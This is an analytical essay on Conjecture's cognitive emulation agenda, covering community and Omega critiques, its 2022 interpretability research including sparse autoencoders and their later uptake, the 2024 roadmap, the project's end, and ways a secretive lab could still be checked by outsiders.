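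Conjecture's plan differed from the older kind of AI in allowing neural networks as components. That weakens the historical objection, but the more work the networks do, the less of the system people understand. Conjecture needed networks that were strong enough to be useful but small or confined enough to be predictable. In a later discussion of the company's 2024 roadmap, Leahy granted that nobody has a theory for telling in advance which tasks suit ordinary code and which need a network. He thought engineers would have to use as much code as they could and develop good habits from there.

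The writer who thought people hard to interpret also compared Conjecture's proposal with the researcher Eric Drexler's "open agency" model, which likewise divides an AI's work among separate components. They wrote that both proposals relied on the assumption that a system made of several parts would be easier to understand and redirect. This is not true of such systems in general, so it has to be demonstrated for a particular design. A system that prints out its plans, for instance, is not necessarily interpretable. Conjecture may have had a design that met this requirement, but it did not publish it, so readers could see the gap but could not tell whether the company had filled it.

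### Was there enough time?

Conjecture admitted that its approach was slower than the usual one, and commenters doubted that it could succeed in time. The reader with a neuroscience background had considered doing something very similar when they expected AGI in about 20 years, but by early 2023 they expected it in less than five. They guessed that finishing within two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and supposed that Conjecture had a handful of people and a few million dollars. They were mostly picturing a partial emulation of the brain, which Conjecture did not intend, so their estimate of the resources needed is probably too high. They said they were more confident about the deadline than about that estimate.

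The commenter's main complaint is still valid despite that mistake. If the plan is slow and AGI is close, someone has to delay AGI, and Conjecture had not mentioned this. The commenter proposed monitoring computing power, better safety tests, and in the worst case police or military action against rogue systems. The announcement contains no such proposal. Leahy suggested a partial one two months later, trading for promises not to build AGI, but he would have had nothing to trade without a working CoEm.

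The sceptic about older AI put the timing problem more exactly by distinguishing two thresholds, one where an AGI is very helpful for solving alignment and one where an AGI is very dangerous. On this view, the distance between them is probably small, and a CoEm is unlikely to be the first system to reach the helpful threshold. When another system does, people can either use it for alignment research or wait for CoEms to catch up, but some system will probably reach the dangerous threshold while they wait. CoEms could therefore succeed technically and still come too late to matter.

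One person had little patience with the idea and said they would have liked it better seven years earlier. Someone replied by pointing out that the first project to sequence the human genome took about ten years, and that a competitor who started nearly seven years later with a completely different technology finished at about the same time. But this comparison works against Conjecture, because the competitor caught up by using a faster method, and Conjecture had called its own method slower.

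### The value of an unusual bet

The same impatient commenter wrote that the announcement had massively lowered their expectations of Conjecture. They argued that a small group is useful when it makes things that others can use in their own work, as Conjecture had done with its earlier research. In their view, CoEms had no connection to anyone else's work and would have an effect only if the company was extraordinarily successful.

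A defender drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that since people mostly do not know how to solve alignment, a proposal that is "not obviously bad, and really different from other approaches" deserves credit for being different. The defender liked research that would probably fail but might succeed greatly, because other researchers tend to neglect it and most great things come from such bets. The sceptic about older AI partly agreed. They thought understanding Magic directly was more promising, but since many people were already trying that, maybe somebody should try something else.

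This is a reasonable way to run a field, and it justifies some very unlikely projects. But a field benefits from such projects partly by learning from the ones that fail. If an open project tries ten ways of dividing a task into understandable steps and nine do not work, the next group can skip those nine. When a closed project fails, other groups learn nothing from it. Conjecture's secrecy therefore removed part of the benefit that justifies an unlikely project, leaving only the small chance of complete success.

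One commenter suggested changes that would have kept the bet and recovered some of the benefit. Conjecture could let other safety groups use and reproduce its research, and leave it to them to fit CoEms into a larger plan. The commenter also suggested that it ask managers at companies such as Microsoft why they had chosen to release dangerous products, then show that a CoEm would serve the same purposes. Another reader asked what the company planned to provide to the rest of the field, such as papers, code, models or consulting. Conjecture did not reply to that either.

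Even a finished system might not have let outsiders judge the agenda. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* imagines a language model that coordinates work but has deliberately never been taught to program. When it needs software, it writes a specification in plain English, and a person or a separate specialised model builds it. Each handover gives people a chance to inspect the work, and checking work is often easier than producing it. The response supports this idea but raises two concerns about Leahy's plan to keep the system private. Outsiders could not distinguish a safe system from any other black box, so they would have to take its safety on trust. And once other companies knew that the new design worked, many would try to replicate it, perhaps with less caution.

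### Omega's critique

The anonymous critics who objected to Leahy's power over the company's secrets called themselves Omega and published their critique on 12 June 2023, about three and a half months after the announcement. They described themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They wrote that they would have preferred to sign their names but thought it unwise for their careers. They warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

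The critique was the second in a series about safety organisations that had received more than $10 million a year. The first was about Redwood Research, and the authors planned to cover Anthropic next. Before publishing, they showed a draft to Conjecture and to a small group of experienced alignment researchers. Afterwards they kept a public list of their changes.

Omega said little about cognitive emulation itself, explaining that it was hard to evaluate because Conjecture was withholding details. They also pointed to the unanswered comments under the announcement. Based on the public information, they thought the project looked "incredibly ambitious" and would need a huge amount of effort and talent, so they doubted that it was feasible. They compared it to process-based supervision, in which people judge an AI by the steps it takes as well as its results.

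Both complaints appear in the critique, and neither goes beyond what the commenters had already written. Omega could safely call the project hard, given its goals, but would have needed to know the method to say more. Omega advised people to prefer most other safety organisations as employers and to give Conjecture no more money until it dealt with their main concerns. This advice rested mostly on other matters, such as the quality of Conjecture's 2022 research, its leaders' experience and its governance. Readers learned almost nothing new from the critique about whether CoEms would work.

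Readers could not check all of the rest. The part of the critique about how Conjecture dealt with people outside the field relied on sources who had asked for confidentiality. The critique acknowledged that readers might find this frustrating and that Conjecture would have difficulty responding, and it encouraged people to ask around and draw their own conclusions. There may have been good reasons to withhold this evidence, as there may have been for Conjecture to hide its methods, but the effect on readers was similar. In June 2023, an outsider reading the plan without its method, or the critique without some of its evidence, had to decide how far to trust the writers.

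### Conjecture's reply

In a reply that Omega printed in full, Conjecture's executives called the critique "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it point by point. They conceded that the company's research output had been weak, as Conjecture had already said publicly, but argued that a disagreement about strategy was turning into an attack on the company's reputation. They thought some of the hostility came from Conjecture's criticism of people in the San Francisco Bay Area safety community for supporting companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

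The executives also objected to the evidence. They wrote that most of the critique came from private discussions in August 2022 with about fifteen people who were helping the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund, give away money, and that either somebody had leaked those discussions or an author had taken part in them. Omega denied this and said more than 90% of the critique came from public information and their own views. Omega removed one reference to a conversation and some figures about the company's growth plans.

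Conjecture described the August 2022 discussions as a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had gone through. That may be true, and it counts somewhat against the charge that the company was closed. But the discussions took place six months before Conjecture announced cognitive emulation, and Omega dated the start of that agenda to November 2022. The discussions can therefore hardly have covered the plan whose details Conjecture was now withholding.

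The executives also complained that the critique did not engage with the company's current direction. The critics answered that there was little public information to engage with. On this point they were clearly right, since Conjecture had chosen how much to publish. The company offered to respond in detail if they rewrote the critique as a list of questions about its plans and beliefs. By then, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees had been waiting three months for answers to such a list. They had written it politely and said openly which parts they did not understand.

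Conjecture also offered to debate its strategy, beliefs or research with anyone in public. Alfour's discussion with Christiano shows that the offer was sincere, and a public debate lets outsiders see where two people differ. The authors thanked Conjecture but wrote that neither they nor many others who had given feedback had time for a debate. A debate is also a poor substitute for a written plan because, although it brings out the reasons for a belief, each side can still decline to discuss anything secret.

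### The argument over the critique

The most detailed objection came from a commenter named Marius, who had no stake in Conjecture and some doubts about CoEms. He thought the critique was far too confident for one written by outsiders. He argued that advising people against working at Conjecture required very strong evidence and was wrong as a blanket statement, because someone who believed in CoEms should probably work there. He also defended the company's approach of trying many things quickly in the hope of one big success. He wrote that researchers will stick to small, safe steps if critics punish every early failure.

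Another commenter, Rohin, was not persuaded, and argued that if a group asks for money because it might have a great success later, funders need some reason to expect that success, so Marius should give his reasons. Rohin also asked why advice against working for an employer should need more evidence than advice in favour, which people give all the time on almost none. Marius changed his mind about this and came to think that Omega had been justified in making a recommendation but should have worded it differently. Omega softened the wording to allow that Conjecture might suit a few people who were excited by CoEms, could work with little mentoring, and would resist any pressure to work on capabilities.

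Since nobody outside Conjecture could assess the method, Marius and Rohin argued about the people and the process that would produce it. Omega did the same when they contrasted Conjecture with the Alignment Research Center, whose three-person theory team had also published little. They trusted that team more because Christiano had produced well-known results before founding it, and they knew of nothing comparable from Conjecture's leaders. A track record is useful evidence when there is nothing else, but it favours established people and would have counted against any young company, even one with a good secret method.

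Other readers sided with Conjecture. One, Mishka, wrote that they would choose the company if forced to take a side, and disliked that the critique had turned a disagreement into a personal conflict within a small community. Another said the critique cherry-picked evidence, the same fault it criticized in Conjecture's research, and attributed to one of the company's posts a claim that the post did not contain.

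The most supportive commenter thought that Conjecture was working on the core problem and needed more staff and money. The commenter imagined that in a few years the leading companies might have an AGI they couldn't trust with much. They might then decide that the best way forward was to break the black box into smaller pieces that people could trust, and come to Conjecture for whatever it had found so far. But they would first have to know that Conjecture had found something.

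A more cautious friend of the company, who had known some of its founders at EleutherAI, was unmoved by the criticism of Leahy but could not recommend Conjecture based on its public research. The commenter thought cognitive emulation might benefit from review by outside experts, since the company seemed to be trying to do cognitive science entirely on its own.

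## What came of the open research and of the closed agenda?

Conjecture did most of its published research in 2022, before it committed to cognitive emulation. Outsiders could test and reuse that work, but they had only a general description of the later plan. One of the 2022 posts helped start a line of research that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all joined within two years. Conjecture released a programming tool from its cognitive emulation work and several accounts of the ideas behind it, but apparently no paper or test result that would let anyone judge whether the ideas worked.

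### Four pieces from 2022

The best-known piece of open research was *Simulators*, an essay that two people published in September 2022 under the joint pseudonym janus. They argued that a language model has no aims of its own and imitates whatever might have produced the text it is continuing. If the text is a villain's speech, the model imitates a villain, and the aims belong to that character (the "simulacrum"). Researchers should therefore ask what the character wants, not what the model wants. The essay offered a way of thinking about language models but little experimental evidence.

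Researchers in mechanistic interpretability would like to match each neuron to one concept, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed looking at regions of a network's activation space instead.

Many networks consist of units that pass a signal on if it is above a threshold and otherwise output zero. Suppose a tiny network has one input and adds the outputs of two units. One unit outputs the amount by which the input exceeds 1, and the other outputs twice the amount by which it exceeds 3. The network's output stays at zero until the input reaches 1, rises one for one until the input reaches 3, and then rises three times as fast. The network therefore follows a different straight-line rule in each of three regions. With many inputs, the regions are many-sided shapes called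 polytopes.

The group reported that an image-recognition network put more boundaries between pictures of different kinds than between pictures of the same kind, so the regions seemed to be related to meaning. The number of regions is a problem, because ten units alone can switch on and off in 1,024 combinations and a large network has far more units.

In November 2022, Beren Millidge and Black turned to weights, the numbers a network learns. They used singular value decomposition, a standard algebraic method that splits a table of numbers into separate operations, ordered by strength, each of which detects one pattern in its input and produces another in its output. In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, they reported that many of the strongest operations in GPT-2 models corresponded to recognisable groups of words. When they deleted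 one operation, the model's predictions changed much more for words in that group than for others.

Sharkey, Dan Braun and Millidge (2022) published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that December, and called it an interim report. Researchers at Anthropic had argued three months earlier that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to separate the concepts again. It is trained to rebuild the original network's activity from a long list of possible features, with a penalty that grows with how strongly it uses them.

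Suppose that two neurons encode three concepts. Concept A is the pattern (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0.6, 0.8). The activity (0.6, 0.8) could come from C alone, or from 0.6 of A together with 0.8 of B. Both rebuild the activity perfectly, but the penalty is 1 for C alone and 1.4 for A and B together, so the autoencoder picks C. This will usually be right as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

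Sharkey's group tested the method on artificial activity built from features they had chosen, so that they could check the answer, and it recovered those features. They also tried it on a small language model, with incomplete results. Although Conjecture's default was nondisclosure, they wrote that they were sharing the work quickly so that others could start extracting features from real networks as early as possible.

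Conjecture's staff also published smaller pieces. The Alignment Forum's list of posts about the company includes a study of layer normalisation, a step in which a network rescales its internal values, and an internal survey of when staff expected AGI and how likely they thought human extinction was.

### Low marks from the critics and from the company

Omega judged most of this research to be low quality and doubted that all of it combined would meet the standard of a workshop paper, a short paper for a specialist meeting with a fairly low bar for novelty. They complained that Conjecture published isolated observations without testing them in other settings, left its assumptions unclear, and seemed to cherry-pick evidence. They also thought it published too early, which they believed lowered standards in the field.

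Omega pointed to two papers from Redwood Research that they thought were more original and more rigorous. One traced how a small language model works out which person a sentence refers to, and the other described a way of testing such explanations. Omega were kinder about *Simulators*, which they found helpful overall, especially for newcomers. But they thought that most people working on the alignment of language models already had similar ideas, and that the essay's boldest claims had no support. One of these, as they read it, was that a model that takes on the persona of a superintelligent AI will be superintelligent.

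Leahy, Black and their colleagues also criticized the company's work in the November 2022 retrospective. They wrote that they had put too much effort into *Simulators*, because experienced researchers with their own intuitions about language models had not found the framing useful. They also thought they had put too much effort into making their work readable and polished, but Omega found many of the same posts hard to understand. Both may be right, since a company can work on presentation for weeks and still leave readers unsure what the evidence is.

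Omega closely examined *Simulators*, the polytope post and the infohazard policy because Conjecture's leaders had been excited about them in the third quarter of 2022. This was a fair way to choose, since it let the company put forward its own favourites. But the sparse autoencoder post, which turned out to matter most, came out in December, too late for that list or the retrospective.

### What other people did with sparse autoencoders

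In June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs posted a replication of Conjecture's experiment, though they did not work there. That September, they published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* with Sharkey and other co-authors (Cunningham and colleagues, 2023). They applied the method to real language models and reported that the features it found were easier to interpret than those from the alternatives they tried.

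A month later Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which cited the Conjecture post. They split the activity of 512 neurons in a very small model into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. In 2024 researchers applied the method to commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Leo Gao, a co-founder of EleutherAI, and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released several hundred trained autoencoders that summer for anyone to study.

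Enthusiasm fell in 2025, when researchers tried to use the features for practical tasks. Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's internal activity, detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoders did. They said they would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoders.

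Sharkey and Braun had themselves begun to explore another method. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun and colleagues, 2025), they tried to divide up a network's weights instead of its activity, which is closer to what Millidge and Black had done at Conjecture. Other researchers kept working with autoencoders, and Google DeepMind released another large collection of them in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models. At the start of 2026, autoencoders were a common research tool, but their practical value was disputed.

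Omega could not have foreseen this in June 2023, and their complaints about rigour still apply to the posts they examined. The December post also fits their criticism of Conjecture, since it was preliminary, mostly about artificial data, and shared early. But publishing it that way allowed strangers to pick it up within six months. This gives some support to Marius, who had defended trying many things in the hope of one big success. One success in four posts is a good rate for that strategy, though the success was a research tool, and nobody has solved alignment with it.

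### Did the post have to be public?

Cunningham and Riggs could replicate the experiment only because Sharkey's group had described it. Sharkey then left Conjecture and worked on the follow-up paper, bringing some of the knowledge with him. He could not have done that with a secret project, because Conjecture asked its employees to sign nondisclosure agreements.

Anthropic would probably have arrived at sparse autoencoders without Conjecture's post. The idea of rebuilding a signal from a few items on a long list goes back to neuroscience in the 1990s, and Anthropic researchers had already named this kind of method as a possible solution when they described the problem in 2022. The post probably saved others some months, a modest benefit that reached a whole field. There is little sign that sparse autoencoders have helped anyone train stronger models faster.

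Leahy might not count the uptake as a benefit. In a LessWrong post about a talk he gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2023, he argued that mechanistic interpretability will probably be net dangerous by default. If he was right, the company's most influential open work was a mistake, and its wide use made the mistake worse. The evidence so far suggests otherwise, though mostly because the method has not proved very powerful for any purpose.

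### The researchers leave

By the time the sparse autoencoder post appeared, Conjecture was already turning to cognitive emulation. The two people who wrote *Simulators* left in late 2022. After the change of direction, many of the interpretability researchers left too, including Sharkey, the autoencoder post's lead author. He and Braun helped start Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

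Conjecture therefore gave up its most productive line of open research just as others were taking it up. It may have had good reasons, since its money was limited and understanding a network's features is a long way from controlling an AGI. But the people who could have produced the next interpretability result now worked elsewhere.

Conjecture's first product, the transcription program Verbalize, had no obvious connection with either kind of research. It came out in early 2023 and was easy to use, but Omega had the impression that it was no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper. Omega knew of no detailed evaluation and thought the program had not yet succeeded commercially, which was unsurprising a few months after its release. Conjecture's undated product page does not mention Verbalize. The page offers a tool named Tactics and custom-built systems for selected business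 customers.

### "We've found something"

In February 2024, Leahy marked Conjecture's second anniversary with a post saying that most of the things the company had tried had not worked. He listed interpretability, simulators and "cyborgism" (people working in close partnership with language models) among the ideas it had explored, and said that after many months of dead ends it had found one that would work. The company, now 20 people, was "all in" on cognitive emulation.

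His history of the idea helps show whether Conjecture was hiding answers or did not have them, which readers could not tell in 2023. The first ideas dated from the late summer of 2022. By early 2023 things were clearer, but many technical questions remained open, and the company needed another year of work before it was sure of its direction. So when Conjecture announced the agenda in February 2023 and declined to give much technical detail, some of that detail did not exist yet. The company did not say so at the time, and gave only the race to build powerful AI as its reason.

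Leahy also described the method more concretely than before. The company broke a mental task into basic building blocks. It then combined language models with ordinary software to perform each block, using three kinds of technique:

- fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task;
- synthetic data, which means training examples that people generate artificially;
- scaffolding, the code that surrounds a model and directs it.

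He wrote that the blocks would work "with perfect accuracy" and that engineers could then combine them to do larger tasks. A CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but it would do ten simple tasks in order without ever failing.

The plan depended on the promise of perfect accuracy, because errors compound along a chain of steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, ten steps in a row succeed about 90% of the time and a hundred steps only 37%. At 95% a step, ten steps succeed just 60% of the time. The same calculation led Conjecture to expect leaks.

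Leahy wrote that if a CoEm can do a task once, it can do it any number of times without fault. Ordinary code can meet this standard, since a program that adds two numbers correctly will go on doing so. The claim is plausible for any fixed program given an identical input, but every new document a language model reads is a new test, so its reliability on new inputs has to be measured. Leahy gave no count of error-free runs. As a rule of thumb, a system that completes *n* varied tasks without an error probably has an error rate below 3 divided by *n*, so 3,000 such runs would have supported a claim of about 99.9% reliability.

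### The 2024 roadmap

Ten months later, Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out five phases of work in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They placed cognitive emulation last, in a part they introduced as speculation. They said they had already done a fair amount of work on that phase and the one before it.

Much of the essay criticizes the way companies build AI. Leahy and Alfour compared AI to a database program at Oracle. According to an anonymous former employee, nobody understands the program's code, so engineers have to run millions of tests after changing a single line. Leahy and Alfour thought AI was worse, since engineers can at least test each part of Oracle's code separately. They wanted people to treat AI as software, and called the kind they had in mind "cognitive software". It would do whatever one could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern.

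Conjecture's first phase was Tactics, an online platform for writing and running small programs that call a language model. One example program is a single line that asks a model to name a random fluffy mammal. Tactics handles databases, logins and other chores, which the company said had slowed its researchers more than any shortage of ideas.

In the next phase they would develop a programming language called CTAC. They took inspiration from Ltac, a language mathematicians use with the proof-checking program Coq. Ltac has a "try" command, which attempts a step and restores the previous state if the step fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for language models, such as one that would make a system review its recent steps and write an assessment of them. They called CTAC an "early proof of concept" and said it was far from complete.

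For the third phase, Leahy and Alfour needed a way to add abilities while keeping the system manageable. They modeled their approach on Voyager, a research project in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs that it can reuse in harder ones. People can read these programs, so the system's skills can be inspected even though GPT-4 cannot. But they noticed that the programs got worse as the collection grew. Early programs did sensible things like making a chest or mining coal, while later ones included a program for catching exactly five fish and a second version of one for mining exactly five pieces of coal.

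A critic had objected in 2023 that a system made of parts is not automatically easy to understand. Voyager is a good example of the problem, and Leahy and Alfour said solving it was the main task of this phase. They proposed that people use better tools to check programs before they run, watch them while they run, and study the record afterwards.

The fourth phase dealt with the knowledge in language models. Developers usually train a model on a mass of data with little control over what it learns. Leahy and Alfour wanted to teach it one piece of knowledge at a time, check what it had inferred, and undo the training if it had learned something unwanted. Ideally they would have started with an "empty" model that had learned the patterns of language but no facts. That was too expensive, so they were experimenting with fine-tuning existing models.

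This would address Charlotte's 2023 question of how people can forecast what an understandable system will be able to do after it learns more. It is probably the most interesting technical idea in the roadmap. Conjecture's readers needed an example of this idea more than of any other, but the essay has none.

The essay covers cognitive emulation itself only briefly. Leahy and Alfour gave the example of mathematicians' proof techniques, many of which spread by word of mouth, and wrote that distilling such intuitions into reusable software would be a major milestone. They had a lot more to say about what human cognition is and how to achieve it, "but that will have to wait for another day". They did not mention infohazards. A LessWrong commenter understood the plan as building a weaker kind of AI with many more levers by patching together calls to language models, and thought that this alone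 would not extend to hard problems.

### Claims without results

Across these documents, Conjecture made several claims that it could have supported with a measurement or a demonstration.

| Date | Claim | Evidence published with it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Conjecture: to its knowledge, cognitive emulation is the only AI design that limits a system's abilities and makes it reason in ways people can understand | Four design rules: no unlimited scaling, no autonomous agents, no big black boxes, and no training of a whole system by a process nobody understands |
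| February 2024 | Leahy: the building blocks work with perfect accuracy | None |
| December 2024 | Leahy and Alfour: the company has made "significant progress" on controlled teaching and thinks it knows how to finish | None; they called the research highly speculative |
| December 2024 | Leahy and Alfour: staff have built tools that look inside a network to help correct prompts | None; the tools were not ready for wider release |
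| Undated | Conjecture: Tactics is a "revolutionary leap" beyond ordinary language models and agents | None; the page promises reliability, oversight and trust |

Conjecture let people try Tactics and CTAC online, so its later work was not wholly closed. But the company described Tactics as the foundation of cognitive emulation, and someone who wrote a program with Tactics would learn very little about whether the finished system could stay within human limits.

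There appears to be no public CoEm system, paper, benchmark score or comparison of CoEm with an ordinary language model. None of the business customers seem to have described their results publicly. Conjecture also seems to have published no negative results from this work before 2026, although it had worked on it for more than two years and some attempts must have failed.

### The end of the project

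Conjecture's website lists nothing newer than December 2024. The last two articles, published within two weeks after the roadmap, teach readers to build simple games with Tactics. There is no sign of any published research in 2025.

In March 2026 Leahy reportedly wrote, in a retrospective on his personal website, that the Conjecture project was coming to an end. He became US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised. His most recent LessWrong post fits this account. In it he announces that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the first American bill to propose such a ban, and describes ControlAI's work on the issue.

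It is unclear whether the company has legally closed, or what happened to its unpublished research. It may have stopped partly because it was running out of money. If each of 20 employees cost $200,000 a year, which is a guess, the $10 million it raised from investors in 2022 would have lasted two and a half years. It would then have needed new investment or substantial revenue, and no later funding round seems to be public.

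### How far the comparison goes

Unlike the closed agenda, the open work reached other researchers, but secrecy was only one of several differences between the two. Interpretability researchers did much of the open work, and many of them left, so the people who worked on cognitive emulation were partly different. Their task was also much harder. Sharkey's group took a few months to show that one method worked on artificial data, whereas a CoEm would have required building a whole system with many working parts.

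The work on sparse autoencoders also benefited because a large company was already interested in the same problem. No comparable company was looking for a way to build bounded, human-like systems, so publishing the cognitive emulation agenda in full might have drawn little interest. The polytope post was just as public as the autoencoder post but seems to have had far less influence.

Secrecy explains fairly well why the open research is easier to judge than the closed agenda. A reader in 2026 can follow the autoencoder work from the first experiment to the disappointing tests of 2025 and say where it helped and where it fell short. The same reader can't tell whether cognitive emulation was a wrong idea, whether Conjecture ran out of money, or whether the company had something good that nobody else has seen.

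### Was there enough time?

Commenters warned in 2023 that general AI models would become very powerful before anyone finished a CoEm. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after Conjecture announced the agenda, so GPT-4 is a convenient starting point for checking that warning.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly seventeen times as long. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, less than three months after Leahy and Alfour had called their programming language an early proof of concept.

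In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, around 270 times GPT-4's figure, or about eight doublings in three years. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it did not consider the figures it published in June for a newer model robust. The exact multiple therefore means little, but time horizons have clearly grown.

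Conjecture could reasonably have objected to this yardstick. METR counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, whereas Leahy was promising systems that never fail at simple tasks. A bank would prefer a program that does a ten-minute job correctly every time to one that does a day's work correctly half the time. But Conjecture published no reliability figures, so nobody can make the comparison that would favour it.

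Progress in general models both helped and hurt the plan. Tactics let users switch from one company's language model to another's, so each new release gave Conjecture a better model that it didn't have to build. But better models also bring more Magic. An engineer with a much stronger model will be tempted to give it a whole task instead of dividing the task into steps that people can check.

By the end of 2024, Leahy and Alfour had accepted a good part of the objection. They wrote that their roadmap assumed people would choose not to go straight for superintelligence, and referred readers to *A Narrow Path*, a separate policy plan, for how that might happen. One of the complaints in 2023 had been that the announcement contained no such proposal. Leahy's new job is to campaign against going straight for superintelligence.

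## How could a small company withhold details and still be checked?

Conjecture could have let outsiders learn whether cognitive emulation was working without telling them how it worked. Several ways to do this existed in 2023, and the company partly used two of them, outside review and a published safety rationale.

### Reviewers who promise to keep quiet

Omega encouraged Conjecture to share more technical detail unless it had concrete infohazards in mind. In that case, Omega wanted it to show the details to a small pool of trusted safety researchers for evaluation.

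Conjecture had planned something like this. In April 2022 Leahy wrote that the company would ask outside alignment researchers whether to publish each piece of work. The policy kept this consultation as a condition for making a project public, and Conjecture thanked external reviewers in its cognitive emulation announcement. But Conjecture needed these people to judge whether a text was safe to release, while Omega wanted someone to judge whether the plan was any good. The policy didn't require outside review of a project unless someone proposed releasing it, so the most secret research got the least checking.

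Reviewers with full access could have published a three-sentence verdict on whether a method existed, whether it would help others train stronger models, and whether it might work. Leahy later said that many technical questions were still open in early 2023, so the reviewers would probably have found that the method partly existed.

Adding three reviewers would have only slightly increased the risk of a leak. By Conjecture's arithmetic, four insiders who are each 99% reliable all keep a secret 96% of the time, and adding three equally reliable reviewers lowers this to 93%. If each reviewer also had an independent one-in-four chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one of them would find it 58% of the time.

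Finding the reviewers is harder, because alignment is a small field and anyone qualified to judge the plan is likely to be a friend or a rival. Conjecture wrote that trust between organisations rested mostly on the threat of a ruined reputation, which it thought was enough in a field that small. Of the four people Conjecture had considered, Christiano and Wentworth had their own approaches to the same problem. Hubinger went to work for Anthropic in early 2023, and that June Conjecture's executives accused Anthropic of building superintelligence because it wanted to. A company of 20 people would also have chosen its own reviewers, and could have picked ones it expected to agree.

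### Results without methods

A company can let outsiders test what a system does without telling them how it works. METR's tests of Claude models, for example, show readers how long a task the models can manage but not how Anthropic trained them.

Conjecture published no measurements of this kind, but it could have run its own replacement test, in which a CoEm takes over a person's job. Suppose a bank supplies 400 old loan applications, 40 of which should be refused. Clerks assess half of them, including 20 of the bad ones, and a CoEm assesses the other half at the same pace. A checker then reads the reasons for each decision without knowing whether a clerk or the CoEm wrote them.

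| | Clerks | CoEm |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans approved | 6 | 4 |
| Of these, caught by the checker | 5 | 1 |
| Bad loans that get through | 1 | 3 |

The CoEm makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder for the checker to spot, so the bank ends up worse off. A real trial would need many more cases to rule out chance. Still, the figures would be direct evidence of whether people can follow a CoEm's reasoning, and would not help a rival train anything.

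Tests are better at showing what a system can do than what it cannot. Conjecture was promising an upper limit on capability, and a system that stays within the human range on loans might exceed it on an untested task. Outsiders would also want to know how much of the system's performance came from the underlying language model. Conjecture could have shown this with little effort by running the same loan applications through the model alone.

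A small company's demonstrations are also sales pitches, so it has a reason to choose tasks that make its work look good. Leahy and colleagues admitted in 2022 that they had spent a few months "over-optimizing" their research to be legible to funders, and that this had slowed progress.

### Saying in advance what would count as failure

Before starting a project, a company can write down what it expects to achieve by certain dates and what would make it give up. Conjecture did not do this publicly for cognitive emulation, although it could judge its own work severely. In the same retrospective, Leahy and colleagues wrote that the clearest sign of progress in interpretability was a new "affordance", meaning something concrete that people can now do differently. By that standard, they judged that the polytope work then had negligible practical use.

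They also reported moving to much faster research cycles. As Marius understood it, the company started a new sprint about every two weeks, wrote up its findings, and moved on if they were not promising enough. One reader of the retrospective asked how the company decided what to work on in each sprint, and nobody answered in the thread.

Conjecture had dropped lines of work before. It could have announced, for example, that by February 2024 a CoEm would do a ten-step task 1,000 times without an error, and that it would abandon the agenda if most of the steps still needed the largest commercial model. These thresholds are hypothetical, but publishing them would not have shown a competitor how to train a network. When Leahy wrote in February 2024 that the company had found something after many dead ends, readers could have compared his claim with the target.

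If a milestone would itself reveal something the company wants to withhold, the company can publish a hash of the text instead. A hash function is a program that turns any document into a short string of characters, and in practice nobody can recover the text from that string. The company could still choose never to release the text, but if it does, anyone can run the same program and confirm that the wording is the original.

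A closed group can report failure without explaining its methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began keeping its new research private by default in 2018, and in 2020 it told supporters that the main line of that work had largely failed.

That kind of honesty is riskier for a small company. A large laboratory can end a project and move its staff to another. Conjecture had put everything into cognitive emulation by 2024, so a finding that ended the agenda might well have ended the company, and the people judging the finding would have lost their jobs. They could have reinterpreted a missed target or quietly replaced it, but outsiders would at least have noticed that the date had passed.

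### A date for looking again

Conjecture set no time limit on its secrecy, but people who find software flaws often do. They tell the company responsible and publish the flaw after, say, 90 days, which gives the company time to fix its product and a reason to do so quickly.

The 90-day deadline makes sense because someone can fix the problem in the meantime. But a trick for training networks faster may be as useful to a rival on day 91 as on day 1. One researcher made this objection by imagining a blog post about a pandemic danger. If its author warned the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the agency then went back to its existing projects, the researcher asked, would anyone still want the post published after 90 days?

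For this kind of secret, a date for reconsideration is therefore better than automatic release. A company could require project members to justify each further year of secrecy to someone outside the project. Under Conjecture's rules, secrets stayed closed by default. Annual renewals would also have let Conjecture publish how many secrets it had kept and how many it had released, if it had been willing.

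LessWrong's annual review of older posts happened to set a date for revisiting Conjecture's announcement, which became eligible at the end of 2024. Readers could then ask how well the idea had held up, but they still had very little evidence to judge it by.

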